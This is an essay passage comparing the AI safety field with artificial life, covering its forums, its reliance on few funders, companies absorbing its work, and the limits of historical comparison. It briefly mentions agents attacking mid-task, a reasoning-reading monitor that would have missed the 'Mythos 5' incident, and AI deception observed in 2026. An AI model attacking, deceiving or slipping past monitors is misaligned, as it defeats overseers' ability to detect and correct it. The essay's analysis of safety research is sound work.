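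The technical problem at the centre of AI safety may be as hard as artificial life's. A researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 said that nobody had a reliable way to make AI systems act as intended, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic itself writes of "unsettled science". But people value partial answers in AI safety. A monitor that stops an agent mid-attack is useful even if nobody understands why the agent attacked. Partial answers can still fail in unexpected ways. Anthropic found that one type of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing was real.

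### Forums and funders

Miller called artificial life's journals "cozy playgrounds", and AI safety's forums are open to the same criticism. To join the Alignment Forum, a researcher must win the trust of existing members, for example by posting on LessWrong. Working in the field professionally isn't enough. When Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they did not publish in machine-learning venues, they typically said that everyone they wanted to reach already worked with them, that they did not know how to write such papers, or that they were too busy.

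This has consequences like those Noble and Husbands described in Prague. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what the parts of a neural network compute. Researchers in the older field of language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability ignore their conferences and reinvent existing methods. But the forums are faster than artificial life's journals were, which matters when a finding may apply only to a model that its maker is about to replace. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, said that even fast conferences take three months to publish a paper, and that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere.

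People in AI safety are at least willing to look for mistakes. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) interviewed people in the field and asked whether the work they favoured could backfire and whether the community had made big mistakes. Artificial life's reviewers did not ask in this way which of their field's fourteen problems might be misconceived.

AI safety funding comes from few sources. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI since January 2024, according to Transformer, which also gets most of its own funding from Coefficient Giving. That is more than four times what NSF gave BEACON in total, and it leaves many organisations dependent on one funder's judgement. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, the charitable venture of cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, became a large supporter of the AI safety community, then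 dissolved when his company went bankrupt. Ahmed and colleagues found that the community survived this. Artificial life also survived the Santa Fe Institute's withdrawal, but it remained small and found no other large patron.

The same few people tend to fill every role. Both Anthropic and AISI turned to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, for an independent review of their incidents. METR's founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies. Its reviews may still be rigorous, and such people may be the only ones who know enough to do them. But outsiders have reason to want a larger pool of reviewers.

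### Would absorption be a failure?

Other fields and companies have already taken over useful parts of AI safety. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review includes work on training language models with human feedback, a method developers now routinely use to make products follow instructions. Companies now test models for dangerous abilities as part of deciding whether to release them, and interpretability attracts university students. The fields that took the useful parts of artificial life left behind Langton's general theory of life, which was a loss for him because he had wanted knowledge.

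AI safety's aim is different, because it concerns what happens in the world. If engineers routinely made every AI system safe, nobody would need a separate field, and its founders could reasonably count that as a success. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh want something close to this when they ask people to treat AI safety as a branch of ordinary technological safety. Artificial life lost people like Dennis Görlich to other subjects, whereas Ahmed and colleagues argue that AI safety's members continue to influence the debate from the companies, universities and policy organisations that employ them.

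However, absorption helps only if companies take the parts that matter. They have a commercial reason to adopt training on human feedback, since an assistant that follows instructions sells better. They have much less reason to adopt methods that slow them down or lead them to cancel a model, just as film-makers kept Reynolds's flocks but overrode them whenever the flocks spoiled a shot. If companies absorb only the safety work that improves their products, that work could even help them build powerful systems sooner without solving the problem of control. OpenAI's decision on Astra is evidence against this pessimistic view. The account of the researcher who left Anthropic supports it, because he said that companies keep building under commercial pressure even though their senior staff are the most worried.

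The way Anthropic found its fourth incident is another argument for keeping a separate field. Its first search covered about 141,000 records but missed a set of them, which the company discovered while gathering material for METR. It then searched about 481 million records and found no further case as serious. An outside body's request led the company to look again, and a safety team entirely inside the company might not have prompted that. Similarly, countries pay independent investigators even though airlines employ their own safety engineers.

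### Arguing from one case

The history of artificial life is weak evidence about the future of AI safety. Because the outcome for artificial life is already known, a writer can easily pick out features that seem to have led to it and then look for them in AI safety. The list of similarities also depends on who compiles it. Both fields had popular books, for example, but so did molecular biology, which did not become marginal. And a shared feature may work quite differently in the two fields, since AI safety studies commercial products worth billions of dollars and artificial life studied programs on a biologist's laptop.

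The lesson also depends on which field is chosen for comparison. Artificial intelligence researchers overpromised for decades before their field prospered, so anyone who compared AI safety with AI would worry much less about large claims. Frickel advises comparing many movements, and the most useful ones here would be fields that began with warnings about, for example, nuclear accidents or dangerous medicines. Researchers could then ask what happened to the warnings once industries began to employ the people who had given them.

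AI safety is also changing too quickly for a comparison to hold for long. Until the summer of 2026, a sceptic could have said that the deception safety researchers feared was mostly theoretical. Miller's argument of this kind counted neural networks among the fields that had stagnated, which is a reason for caution.
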